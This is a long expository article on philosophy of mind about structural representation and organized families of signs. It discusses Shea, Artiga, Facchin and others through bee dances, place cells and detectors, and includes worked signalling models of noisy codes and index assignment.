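This is the same shuffling that leaves payoffs unchanged in the basic sender-receiver model, and it works only because the receiver's rule changes along with the sender's. If the pupil kept its old rule, it would narrow too much in dim light and too little in medium light. The old rule was simpler, since it was 1 mm for every 10 spikes a second, while the new one needs a separate entry for each rate. So the test shows that the light detector is not a structural representation under DEF2, but it can still be organized in Shea's sense. Scrambling it would destroy the organization even if the eye still worked perfectly.

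### Layouts in the brain

The test gives a more surprising result for the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Each cell in V1 responds to a small patch of the visual field, and neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring patches. Maley's *Structural and Analog Representation* treats this as a simple example of structural representation. The cells to the left, right, above and below a given cell represent the areas in the same directions from its patch, as on an ordinary map.

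Artiga reaches the opposite verdict, on one condition. Cells that respond to nearby patches tend to develop strong connections, and long connections use more energy. The layout may therefore exist only because it keeps the connections short. If so, one could move some of the cells without changing their inputs and outputs, and the animal would see just as well. The relation between positions in the cortex would match a relation in the visual field, but the brain would make no use of the match. (Some other relation between the cells could still pass the test.)

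Place cells have almost the reverse arrangement. Neighbouring cells in the hippocampus are no more likely to represent nearby places than two cells chosen at random, except perhaps in some small clusters. But cells that represent nearby places tend to activate each other, and if the hypothesis about route planning is right, the rat uses that relation. A map-like layout is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for structural representation in the sense of DEF2.

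### From learned associations to planned routes

Under DEF2, even some very simple mechanisms count as structural representations. If a bee repeatedly encounters a colour or an odour together with sugar, it learns to extend its tongue-like proboscis in response to the colour or odour alone. Bees associate sugar with colours and odours more easily than with other kinds of stimuli, and pigeons associate a light with food and a tone with danger more easily than the other way round. Artiga explains this by proposing that animals use associative learning to learn which events are causally connected, so they need less evidence for the more likely connections. He accepts that the evidence might equally fit connections that are merely strong correlations. Either way, a link inside the animal has to match a link in the world.

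To show that associative learning passes the test, he imagines a child who paints all the flowers in a garden pink. Nearby bees learn to associate pink with nectar, while bees near a field of sunflowers learn to associate yellow with nectar. When the paint disappears, the first group can no longer find food reliably. Their internal states for pink and nectar still stand for pink and nectar, but the strong link between the two states has no lasting counterpart in the world.

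DEF3 comes from Shea, who holds that the relation must make a difference to later processing or behaviour. Associative learning probably doesn't meet it, because no component of the bee measures how strong the link is. Artiga's example is a proposed solution to the "binding problem". When a person sees a yellow circle and a green square, different parts of the brain process colour and shape, yet the person doesn't see a yellow square. According to one hypothesis, cells for "yellow" and "round" fire in synchrony when the same object has both properties, and other cells detect the synchrony. In 1996, Andreas Kreiter and Wolf Singer recorded from pairs of cells in an awake macaque. The cells fired in synchrony when a single bar crossed the patches to which both responded, but not when two separate bars did. This fits the hypothesis, although what such synchrony does in the brain is still uncertain.

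Synchrony only ever means that two properties belong to one object, so it does not meet DEF4. That definition draws on the psychologist Randy Gallistel's distinction between rich and impoverished representations. In 1990, Gallistel used the word "nominal" for numbers that one can only check to see whether they are the same or different, such as the numbers on football shirts. If the player who scored and the player who committed a foul both wear number 7, they are the same player, but adding that number to another player's would be pointless.

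Template matching allows richer operations. An insect that finds food near a landmark stores a snapshot of the view there. Later, it compares the snapshot with what it sees and moves in whichever direction reduces the difference. Researchers disagree about how bees calculate this difference. In one model, the bee averages the directions of the landmarks in each view and subtracts one average from the other. The size of the difference indicates how far away the food is, so the relation between the two views has content of its own.

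The rat's cognitive map also meets DEF5, because place cells can fire in the order of a route before the rat runs it. Artiga assumes for the sake of the example that rats use these sequences to choose the shortest route.

His examples change in a way that his definitions do not cover. The two states of the cricket's cell are alternatives, so they never occur together. In all the later examples, the vehicles, such as the stored snapshot and the current view or two place cells in one chain, occur together. A bee dance or a lamp can therefore meet DEF1, but it can't meet DEF2 on its own, because only one member of its family occurs at a time. To meet DEF2, the system would have to hold two representations at once, as brains may do when they compare two magnitudes.

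### Are detectors structural representations?

Much of the interest in structural representation comes from doubt about whether detectors represent anything. In 2007, the philosopher William Ramsey argued that a state that carries information must also function as a representation in the system that contains it. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* (2021), uses a gun to illustrate the problem. If the firing pin is touching the bullet, somebody has probably pulled the trigger, and guns contain firing pins because of this connection. But there seems to be no reason to say that the pin represents the trigger. Detectors might be like firing pins, which only pass on a cause. Many philosophers have hoped that structural representations would be a clearer case of representation.

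Alex Morgan cast doubt on this hope in *Representations Gone Mental* (2014) by arguing that detectors are already structural representations. A dashboard oil light has fewer states than a fuel gauge, but he regards both as measuring instruments that work because their states correspond to states of what they measure.

Nirshberg and Shapiro support the same conclusion with a series of imaginary spring scales. The first spring stretches by 1 cm for every gram and stays still in between, so its length corresponds to weight in steps of one gram. The next spring stretches by 1 cm for every two grams, another for every four grams, and so on. The last spring moves only when the weight reaches 100 kg, so it is just a switch that detects heavy objects. Since each spring differs from the one before only in how coarse it is, Nirshberg and Shapiro see no reason to say that the correspondence disappears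 somewhere in the series.

The series shows that there is no sharp boundary between a gauge and a switch. But organization fades along the way, because it requires some pairs of states to be more alike than others, and a switch has only two states, which make one pair. The first spring is organized, since similar lengths stand for similar weights, but it isn't a structural representation in Shea's sense, because a scale shows one length at a time and nothing in it responds to the difference between today's reading and yesterday's.

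Gładziejewski and Miłkowski use a thermostat to distinguish detectors from maps. A metal strip in the thermostat bends as the temperature changes and switches a furnace on or off. They imagine changing the strip so that its shape at 33 °C is more like its shape at 17 °C than its shape at 34 °C. The thermostat could still work, as long as each shape occurred at the right temperature and had the right effect on the furnace. They conclude that a detector doesn't need the relations between its states to match the relations between temperatures, whereas a map can't work without such a match.

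Nirshberg and Shapiro reply that the resemblance may still exist for a user with the right "key". They describe a square grid of 16 brain cells in which the four middle cells are on, forming a small square. The cells could be rearranged into a single row without losing information, as long as later processes still treated each cell as having its old position in the grid. The row would look nothing like a square, but the brain could use it as one. They suggest the scrambled thermostat might work the same way.

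This reply is convincing for the grid if later processes use facts about which cells count as neighbours. It is less convincing for the thermostat, where the key may be only a list of the furnace's responses. One can always define a relation that a one-to-one code preserves, as with Shea's imaginary waggle code I*. Nirshberg and Shapiro recognize a limit of this kind in the case of vervets' alarm calls. Shea had imagined ordering the calls by how high up the predators usually are, with eagles above leopards and leopards above snakes. Nirshberg and Shapiro agree that the three calls together are not a structural representation, because the monkeys do not use this order. But they maintain that each call by itself is a structural representation, since its presence or absence matches the presence or absence of a predator.

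Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also claim that detectors only react, while structural representations can guide behaviour from within. They compare a person who walks a familiar route by turning at known landmarks with a visitor who follows satellite navigation. The walker's surroundings determine each turn, but the visitor's turns depend partly on a stored map. This difference is real, but it doesn't exactly match the difference between detectors and maps. Artiga points to biological clocks, which arguably detect the time of day yet can keep working for some days without outside light.

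In a 2021 paper, Facchin went further than the other critics. He used the most demanding account available, which requires a structural representation to resemble its target, to be useful because of that resemblance, to work without current contact with the target, and to allow its user to detect errors. He argued that some detectors meet all four conditions, and concluded that structural representations, like detectors, only pass on causes.

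### A dispute at cross-purposes

According to Artiga, the two sides probably mean different things by "structural representation". The critics are right if the term means DEF1, because detectors typically satisfy that definition. The defenders seem to have a stricter definition in mind, but they have rarely stated it explicitly.

Facchin later reached a similar diagnosis and withdrew part of his own argument. In Facchin's *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics* (2024), he distinguishes four things that philosophers have called structural representations:

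- A structural map is a single vehicle whose parts stand in the same pattern of relations as the parts of its target.
- A structural simulation is a computation whose steps mirror changes in the target, as when a shop's computer subtracts each sale from its record of the stock.
- A structural space is the range of possible states of a graded detector, such as the possible heights of the liquid in a thermometer.
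- Structural dynamics is a match over time, as when a garage door's sensor switches on and off as cars come and go.

On this classification, every detector has structural dynamics and every graded detector has a structural space, but no detector is a structural map. The height of the liquid in a thermometer at noon, for example, has no parts that mirror the parts of a temperature. Facchin therefore says he was wrong in 2021 to claim that detectors were structural maps. He thinks the subject of the debate had changed several times without anybody noticing.

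Facchin's distinction between spaces and maps is close to Shea's distinction between organized families and structural representations. In a space, the relations hold between alternative states, and in a map they hold between parts of one vehicle. Facchin suggests that Artiga's five definitions all refine the idea of a structural space. The cricket's cell fits that description, but a chain of place cells is a single vehicle with parts, so it looks more like a map.

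### Does structure make a state representational?

Artiga also doubts structuralism, his name for the view that structural representations are a distinctive and exemplary kind of representation because they exploit a structural correspondence. If structuralists adopt DEF1 or DEF2, they have to count detectors or simple associations as structural representations, though they don't regard these as exemplary. If they adopt one of the stricter definitions, the added conditions, rather than the structural correspondence, may be what makes these representations exemplary.

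He argues for this by comparing a rat's cognitive map with a cricket's cell. Most philosophers would agree that the map represents something, but many would deny that the cell does. Both exploit a structural correspondence in a broad sense, so the correspondence doesn't explain the difference. But the map also works offline, and there is an independent reason to think this matters. Representations can be about things that are absent or don't exist, and an animal planning a future route is dealing with something absent. Offline use therefore seems to be the better explanation.

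A structuralist could answer that the two mechanisms do not share the relevant feature, since the rat uses relations between vehicles and the cricket does not. Artiga tries to block this answer with an example of associative learning. A bee that has learned to associate yellow with nectar does use a relation, but its mechanism may be little more than two connected detectors. The argument depends on whether such a bee is a clear case of representation. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski would add that offline activity isn't enough either, since a plan helps only if the imagined route resembles the real one. Artiga accepts that structure helps to explain why planning succeeds, but doubts that it explains why the plan counts as a representation.

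He also doubts that the conditions in the stricter definitions naturally go together. A detector can work offline, and a component can respond to a relation without performing any rich operations. A concept that combines them all might not correspond to a real kind of mechanism. Shea's distinction between dances and maps doesn't depend on this issue, because he counts both as representations and asks only which relations have content.

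To make the idea of structural representation more precise, Mann (2025) argues in *Quantifying information in structural representations* that we can divide the information in such a representation among its parts, and that the relations between the parts carry a measurable amount of information about relations between the things they stand for. On the map of three towns, the gap between two dots might settle whether the towns are more or less than 20 km apart. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the gap provides one bit of information. But a film of two bee dances would also carry information about which patch of nectar was farther away, even if no bee ever used that information. So to distinguish a map from an organized family, we still need to know what the users respond to.

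Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, argues that structural and analog representation are the same kind. He defines an analog representation as one in which some physical magnitude increases or decreases along with the thing it represents. A column of liquid 74 cm high is taller than one 73 cm high, whereas the digits "74" and "73" are merely different. He thinks maps and photographs do the same thing in more dimensions. In a black-and-white photograph, the shade of grey varies from point to point with the brightness of the scene.

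Maley notes that the height of the liquid in a thermometer varies over time, while the shade of grey in a photograph varies across the picture. This is the difference that matters to Shea. Each height replaces the one before it, so you learn only a single temperature from one look at the thermometer. The points of a photograph are all present at once, so one look is enough to see which of two places is brighter.

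## The arguments that organization is an advantage, and the objections

In the basic sender-receiver model, a scrambled code gets the same payoff as an organized one, so anyone who thinks that organization is an advantage has to point to something the model leaves out. Shea proposes that organized families of signs are easier to build, cover new cases, tolerate errors and are easy to compute with. He had already made the first three points in 2014 and 2018, and he presents the fourth, about computation, as his own addition in 2023.

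### One mechanism for many signs

The argument from efficiency is that a receiver that responds correctly to each sign takes less work to build when the system is organized. If the right responses follow no pattern, the receiver needs a separate mechanism, or at least a separate instruction, for every sign. If they follow a rule, one mechanism that carries out the rule is enough. Shea says that a brain with one detector for 3 objects, another for 4 and so on would be "unwieldy".

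Shea takes his contrast between monkey calls and bee dances from Camp (2021), *Representation in Cognitive Function by Nicholas Shea*, a review of his 2018 book. Camp observes that the three vervet calls have in common only that each connects a type of predator to a type of response. A monkey's way of handling the eagle call doesn't help it with the snake call. In an animal's sense of quantity, by contrast, one internal magnitude rises with one external magnitude, which generates an indefinite number of representations. Camp adds that many such systems track several properties, such as duration, distance and number.

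The saving depends on the size of the family. A list for ten dances needs ten distances, while the rule needs one number, such as 100 metres per waggle. Three alarm calls would leave little to save even if a rule were possible, and none is, because looking up, looking down and climbing are not points on a scale. So the argument also depends on the right responses varying in an orderly way. If they don't, rearranging the signs won't allow one simple mechanism to produce them.

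Some animals seem to manage with separate mechanisms. Shea mentions the mantis shrimp, which plausibly has a different detector for each of a dozen colours and no common scale of similarity. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a reply to reviewers of his book, he discusses a frog that has no working brain but can still wipe irritants off many parts of its body, and he allows that it may have only a collection of direct reflexes.

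A shared mechanism also has a weakness, because one fault can affect every sign that depends on it. If a bee's estimate of distance per waggle drifts by a tenth, every dance will send it to the wrong place, whereas a monkey that stops responding to the snake call can still look up when it hears the eagle call.

It is less clear whether efficiency is a merit of representing or only of the machinery. An engineer could describe the bee's mechanism as a device that converts waggles into flight distances, without mentioning nectar, and the device would be just as efficient. Shea says that a system gets this merit from the causal relations among its vehicles and between its vehicles and the world. He then argues that uniform causal relations lead to organized contents. Many theories hold that a vehicle's causes and effects help to fix its content, so if one uniform causal relation covers a whole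 family, those theories will probably assign contents by a uniform rule too. Shea doesn't defend this step in full, because that would require a complete theory of content. If he is right, the uniform machinery both makes the system efficient and organizes its contents, so organization is a sign of efficiency but not its source.

The neuroscientist John Krakauer objected that systems this simple contain no real representations, because they have no internal model that can run independently of current input. Shea replied that whether a system has representations is a different question from whether we need them to explain its behaviour. We don't need general relativity to explain the path of a cannonball, but the structures the theory describes still exist on Earth. This reply defends the claim that simple systems represent things, but it does little to show that representing makes them efficient,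 since Shea grants that we may not need to mention content to explain what they do.

Efficiency might also help to explain how organized codes begin. In his 2013 paper, Shea reports a suggestion that a bee returning from farther away has less energy left and so waggles less. Real bees do the opposite, but the general idea is plausible. If some bodily quantity already varies with what the signs stand for, the sender needs no extra machinery to produce organized signs, but would need it to scramble them.

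### Signs that nobody has used before

Suppose that, by chance, no bee danced for nectar at 400 metres while the dance was evolving. Today a bee finds some and performs four waggles. Shea argues that the other bees will fly the right distance, and not by accident. Bees evolved a mechanism that turns waggles into flight distance by a simple transformation, which applies to four waggles whether or not any earlier bee performed them.

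That explains why the new dance works. Shea also holds that it already has a content, and his 2013 paper explains this with Millikan's theory of functions. A proper function is, roughly, an effect for which natural selection preserved something, as it preserved hearts for pumping blood. Some proper functions are relational, meaning that the function is to produce something that bears a certain relation to something else. The mechanism that produces bee dances has the relational function of sending other bees in whatever direction corresponds to the angle of the dance. Applying that relation to a dance's own angle gives the dance a derived proper function. A dance at 84 degrees to the vertical has the derived function of sending bees 84 degrees away from the direction of the sun, even if no bee has danced at that angle before. In Millikan's theory functions determine contents, so the dance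 also has a content.

The same reasoning covers new combinations. Perhaps earlier bees danced for nectar at 84 degrees and for nectar at 300 metres, but never for nectar at that combination of direction and distance. The two relational functions together give the new dance its content. Millikan calls this ability to produce new meaningful signs productivity, and thinks nothing is a genuine representation without it.

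A list can't be extended in this way. Senders and receivers that evolved to use Shea's scrambled waggle code I* would also have a relational proper function, but the relation would be the list of five distances, which has no entry for six waggles. Camp makes a similar point about vervets, whose system could represent a fourth predator only in the sense that something might rebuild it.

One objection is that lists can grow. People often coin names, and Camp notes that rats appear to have a stable mechanism for recruiting new place cells, which might assign each cell its location individually, like a name. Shea agrees that a regular way of coining new representations is a "good-making" feature of a system. But a new name is useful only to those who have learned what it stands for, while a watching bee can follow a four-waggle dance the first time it encounters one. Names also have an advantage,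 because people can give them to anything, whereas new dances can only indicate further distances and directions.

Kripke's puzzle about rules also applies to new dances. Suppose bees have only ever performed dances of one to ten waggles. Their history fits the rule "100 metres per waggle", but it fits "100 metres per waggle up to ten, and 1,000 metres for anything more" equally well. A dance of twelve waggles means 1,200 metres under the first rule and 1,000 metres under the second.

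Shea would look at the mechanism to decide between the two rules. If the bees' flight distance levels off at 1,000 metres, the second rule describes them, and if it keeps rising, the first does. But if a new dance means whatever distance the followers would fly, they can't misinterpret it. To allow for misinterpretation, we need an ideal rule that the mechanism only approximates, and a reason to choose one ideal over another. Shea says that the theory of content gives a precise rule that the system's operation has at least approximately followed. That doesn't decide between the two rules, because both fit everything the bees have done.

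The problem is milder inside the tested range. If three waggles mean 300 metres and five mean 500, any rule without sudden jumps will give four waggles a meaning near 400. Outside the range, a rule may stop producing usable signs. In Planer and Godfrey-Smith's imaginary code of 110 − N decibels, a threat at 120 metres would require a call of −10 decibels, which is fainter than most people can hear. Shea claims only that our sense of quantity can represent new quantities within its overall range.

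An organized system gives an answer for every sign within its range, but this is an advantage only where the right answers follow its rule. Suppose that listeners run faster when a call is louder, because a louder call means the predator is closer. If the predator is too close to outrun, the best response may be to freeze, but a listener that follows the rule will run even faster.

### Small errors and large ones

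Noise inside and outside the brain constantly disturbs firing rates. Shea argues that this does little harm in an organized family, because a small disturbance produces a similar rate, which represents a similar number, and a nearly right number is usually good enough. In his example, an animal compares two collections and picks the larger one, and a slight error about either collection will seldom change its choice.

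We can test the reasoning on his two waggle codes, the orderly I and the scrambled I*. Suppose a follower miscounts by one waggle and is equally likely to confuse each of the four neighbouring pairs of dances. Its average error is then the average gap between the distances that neighbouring dances stand for, which is 60 metres under I and about 151 metres under I*. If the bee can find nectar within 50 metres of where it starts searching, it still finds the nectar after three of the four confusions under I, but after only one under I*.

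Organization has this benefit only if noise tends to turn signs into similar signs. If the follower were equally likely to mistake any dance for any other, so that it took one waggle for five as often as for two, the average error would be 111 metres under both codes, because they use the same five distances and every pair would be equally likely to get mixed up. The similarity also has to be the kind that the code uses. Binary numerals are in numerical order, but a fault that flips a single digit can turn 0 (0000) into 8 (1000).

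The benefit also depends on payoffs. If the bee can search only within 10 metres, every confusion ruins the trip under either code, and if it can search within 250 metres, none does. Code I is better at search distances in between, where a small error is harmless but a large one isn't. In some tasks, even tiny errors do harm. Shea describes neural accumulators, which collect evidence until the total reaches a bound and triggers a decision. When the total is just below the bound, a slight disturbance can change the entire response.

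Unorganized codes can tolerate noise in a different way, which Shea himself describes, though for another purpose. He considers an artificial neural network trained to classify pictures of clothing, in which the patterns of activity form clusters. If the later stages respond only to which cluster a pattern belongs to, the clusters work as symbols and variation within a cluster has no effect. A small disturbance therefore usually does no harm, whereas in an organized code it causes a small error. But a disturbance big enough to push a pattern into another cluster may make the network mistake a shirt for a shoe.

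So the choice is between frequent small errors and rare large ones, which mathematical models of noisy signalling can quantify. Distinct calls make sense for vervets because no useful response lies halfway between looking up and looking down. Some systems might keep errors both rare and small. Shea imagines a network whose clusters stand for individuals and lie in order of social dominance. If the network mistook one individual for its neighbour in that order, it would still have the rank nearly right.

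### Adding and comparing

Shea's argument about computation is that organized families of representations allow a brain to calculate with simple circuits. Animals often have to combine several pieces of information before they act, so their brains need physical processes that give correct results when the inputs are correct. Simple physical processes tend to treat similar vehicles in similar ways, so if the contents vary in step with the vehicles, such a process can perform a useful calculation.

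His example has three brain cells and is an idealization of how real number neurons might work. The firing rates of the first two cells represent the numbers of objects in two groups, and the third cell fires at the sum of their rates. Suppose that each object adds 2 spikes a second. Groups of 3 and 5 objects produce rates of 6 and 10, so the third cell fires 16 times a second, which represents 8 objects. In general, if a rate of r represents cr objects, then

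c(r₁ + r₂) = cr₁ + cr₂

and the third cell always represents the correct total.

If we scramble the code so that 1, 2, 3 and 4 objects produce rates of 4, 8, 2 and 6, the third cell fires 12 times a second for groups of 1 and 2 objects, and also for two groups of 4. Reinterpreting the third cell can't fix this, because its rate no longer distinguishes a total of 3 from a total of 8. The brain could store the answer to every sum instead, but for numbers up to 100 it would have to cover 10,000 pairs, or 5,050 if it ignored their order.

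The adder needs more than similarity, however. Suppose firing rates were proportional to the logarithm of the number of objects. Similar rates would still represent similar numbers, so the family would still be organized. But log a + log b = log ab, so the same three cells would multiply, and groups of 3 and 5 would give 15. A background rate would also make the adder give wrong answers. If each cell fired 4 times a second for no objects and 2 more times for each object, groups of 3 and 5 would produce rates of 10 and 14. The third cell would fire 24 times a second, which represents 10 objects instead of 8.

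Shea says that treating the relation between rate and number as a straight line is a harmless simplification. It is harmless if the claim is only that organized families can perform some useful computation, but the shape of the relation determines which computation they can perform. The sum is correct because adding rates corresponds to adding objects. Any scale with that property also gives similar rates to similar numbers, but similarity alone doesn't produce the sum.

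Planer and Godfrey-Smith give another example, in which an animal has hidden several items of food and needs to know which of two it hid more recently. The strength of one connection between neurons represents how long ago the animal hid item A, and the strength of another represents how long ago it hid item B. A stronger connection means that less time has passed, so the animal's brain only has to determine which connection is stronger.

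In an unorganized system, the brain would have to store in advance, for every pair of strengths, which one stood for the longer time. With 50 distinguishable strengths, there are 1,225 pairs. A more efficient system could use a list of 50 entries to translate each strength into a duration, then compare the durations. But it would have to represent the durations in a way that made them easy to compare, so it would be translating an unorganized code into an organized one.

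These examples suggest that organization helps computation largely because it is more efficient, as it is for storing signs, but on a bigger scale. A long enough list would give the same answers as the adder or the comparison. But a list of signs grows with the number of signs, while a list of pairs grows roughly with the square of that number, so organization is far more valuable for computation. The adder can also total two groups it hasn't added together before, which a list of past sums can't do.

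Planer and Godfrey-Smith conclude that as signs in the brain evolve to be more organized, computation takes fewer resources. It then becomes worthwhile to represent more states of the world, because the animal can do more with each representation. Signals between animals mainly transmit information, so they benefit less from this feedback. They think this partly explains why signs with syntax, or even the beginnings of it, are so rare in animal communication, and suggest that such signs may be more common inside brains.

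### When a comparison makes the relation matter

The animal with the hidden food is a difficult case for Shea's distinction between organized families and structural representations. He says bee dances are not structural, because no two of them are ever considered together. But the animal's two connections exist at the same time, and its choice depends on which is stronger. The relation "stronger than" seems to represent "hidden more recently than". If so, the pair meets Shea's definition of a structural representation. His own example of choosing the larger of two collections seems to have the same feature.

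Shea replies that the adder can be described causally as taking two firing rates as inputs and producing a third as output, without mentioning any relation between the inputs. This reply is less convincing for a circuit that compares two items. That circuit also has two inputs, but its rule is to choose A if A's connection is stronger than B's, so the rule includes a relation between them. By Artiga's reasoning about template matching, the difference between the two connections indicates which item is older, much as the difference between an insect's two views indicates the distance to food.

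One possible objection is that only the result of the comparison represents that A is more recent, and the relation between the connections merely helps to produce that result. But the same objection could be made about a traveller who measures the gap between two dots on a map with a ruler. The ruler reading is the result there, yet Shea counts the gap itself as a sign.

Camp argues that the distinction is unsettled even for Shea's main example of a structural representation, the rat's cognitive map. She imagines three ways in which a rat's brain might find the shortest route:

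- It could keep a list of pairs of neighbouring places, join them into routes and label each route with a numeral for its length.
- It could replay chains of place cells and time each chain with an internal magnitude that grows with duration.
- It could let activity spread from the starting cell until it reached the goal, and then switch off the cells that were not on a route.

All three systems could find the same route. Shea replied that the list involves no structural representation but that the replayed chains do, because the brain uses the activation of one cell by another to track how close two places are. He agreed with Camp that only the third system should be called a "cognitive map", because only that system has a single representation that covers relations across much of the rat's surroundings. He also conceded that much of the evidence about replay is compatible with the list.

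The second system contains both kinds of representation, since the chains are structural and the durations form an organized family. The food-hiding animal is probably similar. Its connection strengths belong to an organized family, and two of them form a small structural representation when the brain compares them. If so, the example is weaker evidence for the value of organization alone, because the advantage comes partly from structural representation. The adder is better evidence, since it doesn't have to respond to how its two inputs compare.

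### Does every process compute something?

The same adding circuit performs addition under one code and multiplication under another. If we may assign contents however we like, it can also perform a huge number of other calculations. Philosophers of computation discuss an extreme version, in which a wall or a bucket of water carries out any computation under a suitable interpretation. Shea recognizes that this threatens his argument, because if every process is useful for computing something, it is trivial to say that organized families are useful for computation.

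He answers by restricting the interpretations. The process must be a real part of how the system works, so that similar values of some property, such as firing rate, have similar causes and effects. The vehicles must also have a relation to the world that the system could exploit, such as a reliable correlation. Once both conditions are met, we ask which calculations the process could perform on the things the vehicles correlate with. If the first two cells correlate with the number of objects in two groups, the third is suited to calculating the total number. If they also correlate with the objects' surface area, the third is suited to calculating the total area too.

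Shea accepts that these restrictions don't reduce the possibilities to one. He chooses between number and area by looking at the task the system has to perform. An animal that needs to know how many offspring it has is using the circuit to add numbers, even if the circuit could add areas. He admits that this is an outline, and that a full account of when a system uses a computation would need a finished theory of content.

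His reply shows that the claim isn't trivial, but it doesn't rule out scrambled codes. Each firing rate in a scrambled code could correlate perfectly with some number of objects, and the system could exploit that correlation. However, the adding cell would then group together totals such as 3 and 8, which is hardly ever useful. So the advantage of organization in computation depends on which tasks animals face, as well as on how their cells work.

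Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, objects that Shea ties content to the successful performance of tasks, although much of what cognitive science explains is neither success nor failure. For example, people shown the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it may become more likely to write "lamp" when they list furniture. Shea replied that "success" implies no value judgement, and that in many of Rupert's cases misrepresentation explains why something goes wrong.

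Rupert also doubts that brains compute definite functions. Their processes are noisy, interfere with one another and are often assembled as needed. He thinks there are limits to how far we can set the noise aside and talk about an underlying competence. He could claim to have the competence to play tennis as well as Roger Federer and never show it, but examining his muscles would show that he lacks it. This is a serious problem for an account of complex thought but less so for the adder, because Rupert accepts that narrowly defined functions are the most likely to be stable. His example is the calculation of retinal disparity, the difference between the images in the two eyes.

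Shea has also responded to the philosopher Frances Egan, who argues that his account contains an unrecognized pragmatic element. If the interests of the scientist describing the circuit partly determined whether it represents number or area, they would also partly determine which computation it performs. The circuit would still need as few resources and be as reliable, but its usefulness for adding numbers would no longer depend on the animal alone.

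### What the scrambled code lacks

Shea conceded in his 2013 paper that the scrambled code I* would serve the watching bees as well as the code I does if it were equally reliable. His *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) adds that in many cases there is a clear match between relations that the users don't rely on. These statements seem to conflict with his claim that organization has four advantages.

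Most of the conflict disappears once the concession's assumptions are clear. It assumes bees that already respond correctly to every dance in I*, so it ignores how hard it is to build them. The same paper says that orderly codes are probably easier to implement and are "easier codes to crack". The concession also covers only the five dances in the table. If a bee found nectar at a sixth distance, only followers of I would have a rule to apply. Finally, each follower acts on a single dance, without adding it to another or comparing the two, so no computation is involved.

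Error tolerance is harder to reconcile with the concession, because "equally reliable" can mean two things. If it means that followers misread dances equally often under both codes, the concession is too generous, since a follower that miscounts by one waggle usually goes much further wrong under I*. If it means instead that errors do equal harm under both codes, the concession rules out the advantage that Shea later claims. So I* is as good as I for the bees that use it only if they make no mistakes, or if their mistakes do equal harm under either code.

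## What mathematical models of signalling show

In the basic sender-receiver model, a scrambled code does exactly as well as an organized one. The proof assumes that every signal arrives intact, so the receiver can undo any shuffling by the sender. If noise changes some signals on the way, the shuffling and its reversal no longer cancel, and it can matter which signal stands for which state.

### Eight signals in a row

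Suppose there are eight equally likely states, numbered 1 to 8, and eight signals in a row, such as lamps of increasing brightness. The receiver reads a signal correctly with probability 0.8 and otherwise mistakes it for a neighbour. If the signal has two neighbours, the receiver is equally likely to mistake it for either; a signal at the end of the row has only one. The receiver always acts as if its reading were correct. If the true state is s and the receiver acts as if it were t, the loss is (s − t)², so an error of one step gives a loss of 1 and an error of three steps gives a loss of 9.

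In the organized code, signal 1 stands for state 1, signal 2 for state 2, and so on. Every mistake is then one step, and the average loss is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. In a scrambled code, two neighbouring signals may stand for any two states. Of the 28 pairs of states, seven are one step apart, six are two steps apart, and so on down to the one pair that is seven steps apart. The average squared gap is therefore

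(7×1 + 6×4 + 5×9 + 4×16 + 3×25 + 2×36 + 1×49) / 28 = 12

and the loss, averaged over all 40,320 pairings, is 0.2 × 12 = 2.4. Only two pairings get the loss down to 0.2, the organized code and its reverse.

A receiver that knows about the noise can lower its average loss a little by aiming at the average of the states that might have produced the signal. The loss falls to about 2.0 for the scrambled codes and about 0.195 for the organized code, so most of the difference remains.

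The result changes if we change one assumption at a time:

| Which signals get confused | What a mistake costs | Loss of the organized code | Average loss of all pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours only | The square of the error | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Neighbours only | 1 for any error | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Any two, equally often | The square of the error | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Neighbours only | 1 if an odd state is taken for an even one, or the reverse | 0.2 | about 0.114 |

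As with Shea's two waggle codes, the organized code loses its advantage if small errors are as bad as large ones (second row) or if noise is as likely to confuse dissimilar signals as similar ones (third row).

The last row describes a task in which odd and even states require opposite acts. The organized code is worse here than a typical scrambled one, because neighbouring numbers always differ in being odd or even, so every mistake leads to the wrong act. In a scrambled code, 16 of the 28 possible pairs combine an odd state with an even one, and the loss is 0.2 × 16/28. Putting the states in the order 1, 3, 5, 7, 2, 4, 6, 8 is better than either. Only a confusion between the two middle signals, which stand for 7 and 2, then causes a wrong act, and the loss falls to 0.025.

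A code tolerates noise well if signals that are easily confused with each other represent states that call for similar acts. Other similarities between the states make no difference.

Zuidema and Westermann, in *Evolution of an Optimal Lexicon under Constraints from Embodiment*, give a general formula for such cases. Let P(m\*|m) be the probability that the receiver understands m\* when the sender means m, and let V(m\*, m) be the value of that outcome. With M equally frequent meanings, the success of the code is

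C = (1/M) Σ P(m\*|m) V(m\*, m)

where the sum runs over every combination of intended and understood meaning. P depends on the sender's rule, the receiver's rule and a table of how often each signal passes for each other signal. The similarity of signals enters the formula only through that table, and the similarity of meanings only through V.

### Circles and binary digits

Engineers call their version of the eight-state problem index assignment. To send a measured quantity, such as a sound level, over a noisy link, they have to decide which signal should stand for which level. Yao and Mow (2020), in *Optimal Index Assignment for Scalar Quantizers and M-PSK*, studied radio signals that differ only in phase, the wave's position in its cycle. Phases lie on a circle, so the eighth signal is a neighbour of the first.

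Numerical order is a poor way to arrange the states on a circle. Seven of the eight neighbouring pairs are one step apart, but the eighth joins state 8 to state 1, and confusing those two gives a loss of 49. If the receiver again mistakes one signal in five for a neighbour, the average loss is 1.4. Yao and Mow proved that a zigzag order is best, which for eight states is 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 7, 5, 3. Neighbours are then at most two steps apart, and the average loss falls to 0.65. The proof covers every noise level and also receivers that hedge, as long as the states are equally likely and closer phases are easier to confuse. In their simulations, the zigzag performed as well as the usual binary labelling with as little as about half the signal power.

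The numbers in the zigzag code rise on one side of the circle and fall on the other, so the code has no consistent direction. But similar signals still stand for similar states, and that similarity, rather than order, makes the code useful.

Yao and Mow report an earlier proof that ordinary binary numerals minimize the average squared error when digits flip at random, even though flipping one digit can change the number a great deal. Suppose each of our eight states has a three-digit numeral, and noise flips one digit in a fifth of cases, with each digit equally likely. The flip changes the number by 1, 2 or 4, so the average squared error is 0.2 × (1 + 4 + 16)/3 = 1.4.

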